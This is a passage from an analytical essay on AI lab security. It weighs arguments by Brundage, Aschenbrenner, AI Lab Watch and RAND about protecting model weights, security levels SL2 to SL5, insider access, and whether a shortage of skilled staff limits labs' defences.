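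He and Aschenbrenner could both be right about different controls. A lab might work hard on a guarded interface to its weights and still neglect an old server. UnitedHealth neglected one while spending $300 million a year on security. What a lab "thinks it can afford" also depends on how much friction its leaders expect, and the Carnegie Mellon surveys suggest that people overestimate the friction of a control before they have tried it.

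Brundage argues that companies can protect weights because the file is so large that limits on outbound data are practical, and because almost nobody needs to copy it, since an interface is enough for most work. He compares weights with the private keys behind secure websites, which are very valuable and which their owners routinely protect while billions of people rely on them. Weights are a little harder to protect than this comparison suggests, because a key fits in a special device, while a large model runs on thousands of chips. Brundage admits that the hardware meant to keep weights encrypted during use did not yet work at full scale. Defence against criminals depends less on that hardware, so his argument is stronger for baseline security than for defence against the state attackers he mainly had in mind.

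He would give up on protecting most research ideas, because a person can carry one out in their head and pass it on in a sentence. Aschenbrenner disagrees, because he thinks that only dozens of people need to know the key details of a breakthrough and that a lab can vet and monitor them. The Gordon-Loeb model helps to clarify the disagreement. In its second class of functions, spending on very vulnerable information is wasted, because the information leaks through too many channels for any affordable sum to make much difference. A secret may be worth guarding if only a few dozen people know it, but Aschenbrenner says that thousands did at the time. A lab in that position would first have to cut the number, which would impose the friction that Brundage fears.

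Brundage also argues that labs can share the cost. Governments or philanthropists could pay for secure interface designs that every lab can use. This would help small labs most, because they would otherwise pay the fixed cost of designing an interface for only a few researchers. Single sign-on shows that a mature tool can be both safer and more convenient.

### AI Lab Watch on plans that stop short

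AI Lab Watch argues that companies' published plans reach only SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful AI, which would need SL5. It also argues that labs should start early on the slow parts of SL5, because getting there in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive. The author presents these claims as impressions from conversations with security specialists and gives no schedule or budget to support the two-year figure.

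Both claims concern states. A plan that stops at SL3 still contains the whole criminal-resistant baseline, but some plans set a lower level. AI Lab Watch judged that OpenAI's "High" standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better, though the wording was too vague to be sure. Sella Nevo of RAND, who co-authored its work on security levels, criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo pointed out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that SL2 would not stop cybercrime syndicates. If labs did only what those plans require, they would leave out part of the baseline.

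AI Lab Watch also objects to Anthropic's exclusion of insiders who can request access to the weights, because many outsiders can hack an employee. Anthropic requires a second person to approve access, which answers part of the objection because a thief would need to deceive or compromise two people. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic added the exclusion late because it couldn't meet the original standard in time, but this is a guess about Anthropic's motives.

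SL5 is a far larger undertaking than the baseline. Nevo's proposal for data centres that could resist the most capable states would require tens of billions of dollars and government ownership, while a lab can already buy most of what it needs to defend against criminals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that closing the gaps in weight security would require substantial investment, but that coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly. The difficulty of SL5 therefore doesn't justify a lab's lack of hardware keys.

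### The case for scarce people and time

Most explanations so far focus on incentives, but even a lab with plenty of money and willing leaders might be unable to do everything at once. There is some support for this view in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. The paper reports that companies may adopt available fixes late or never because of cost, limited organizational capacity, or the work of fitting them into their systems.

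The best argument that a talent shortage weakens lab security is that few people understand both intruders and large training clusters. Suppose ten labs each need 20 of these people and only 100 exist. A rich lab can fill all its posts by paying more, but it hires from the other labs, so the ten together still have half of what they need. New specialists take years to train. If this argument is right, several labs would lack a competent team even if every lab had a generous budget and sincere leaders.

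This would show that a shortage of skilled people limits the industry as a whole. It wouldn't excuse underinvestment by a lab that can outbid the others for staff, and it doesn't apply to simpler fixes that engineers transferred from product teams can make. The argument is strongest for young labs with small teams, and for designing limits around the model weights, which few suppliers can help with.

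There is little evidence to test this case. Nobody has published a count of these specialists, or of approved posts that labs can't fill. None of the ten most important priorities in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues is to train or recruit more security staff, which is surprising if a shortage of them is the main obstacle. But the list covers projects for the whole field, and much of it concerns threats from states. The item ranked most cost-effective, a shared collection of trusted tools and guidance, would help most where expertise is scarce. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could expand its market.

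Adding staff may not speed up security work, because some steps have to follow one another. To limit the data leaving a cluster, for example, a lab has to learn what normally leaves, set a limit, run experiments under it, find out what breaks and adjust it. If each round takes a month and the lab needs six, doubling the team won't bring the work down to three months. Aschenbrenner made this argument about defences against states, which he thought would need years and repeated rounds of improvement. For the baseline, it probably applies to the outbound limits and the interface to the weights, while work on laptops, logins and remote access can proceed at the same time.

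AI models may relieve part of the shortage. AI Lab Watch expects them to greatly speed up some security work, and advises labs to start with the work that models won't speed up. For example, a model can search code for flaws, but a lab still needs a month to observe a new limit in normal use.
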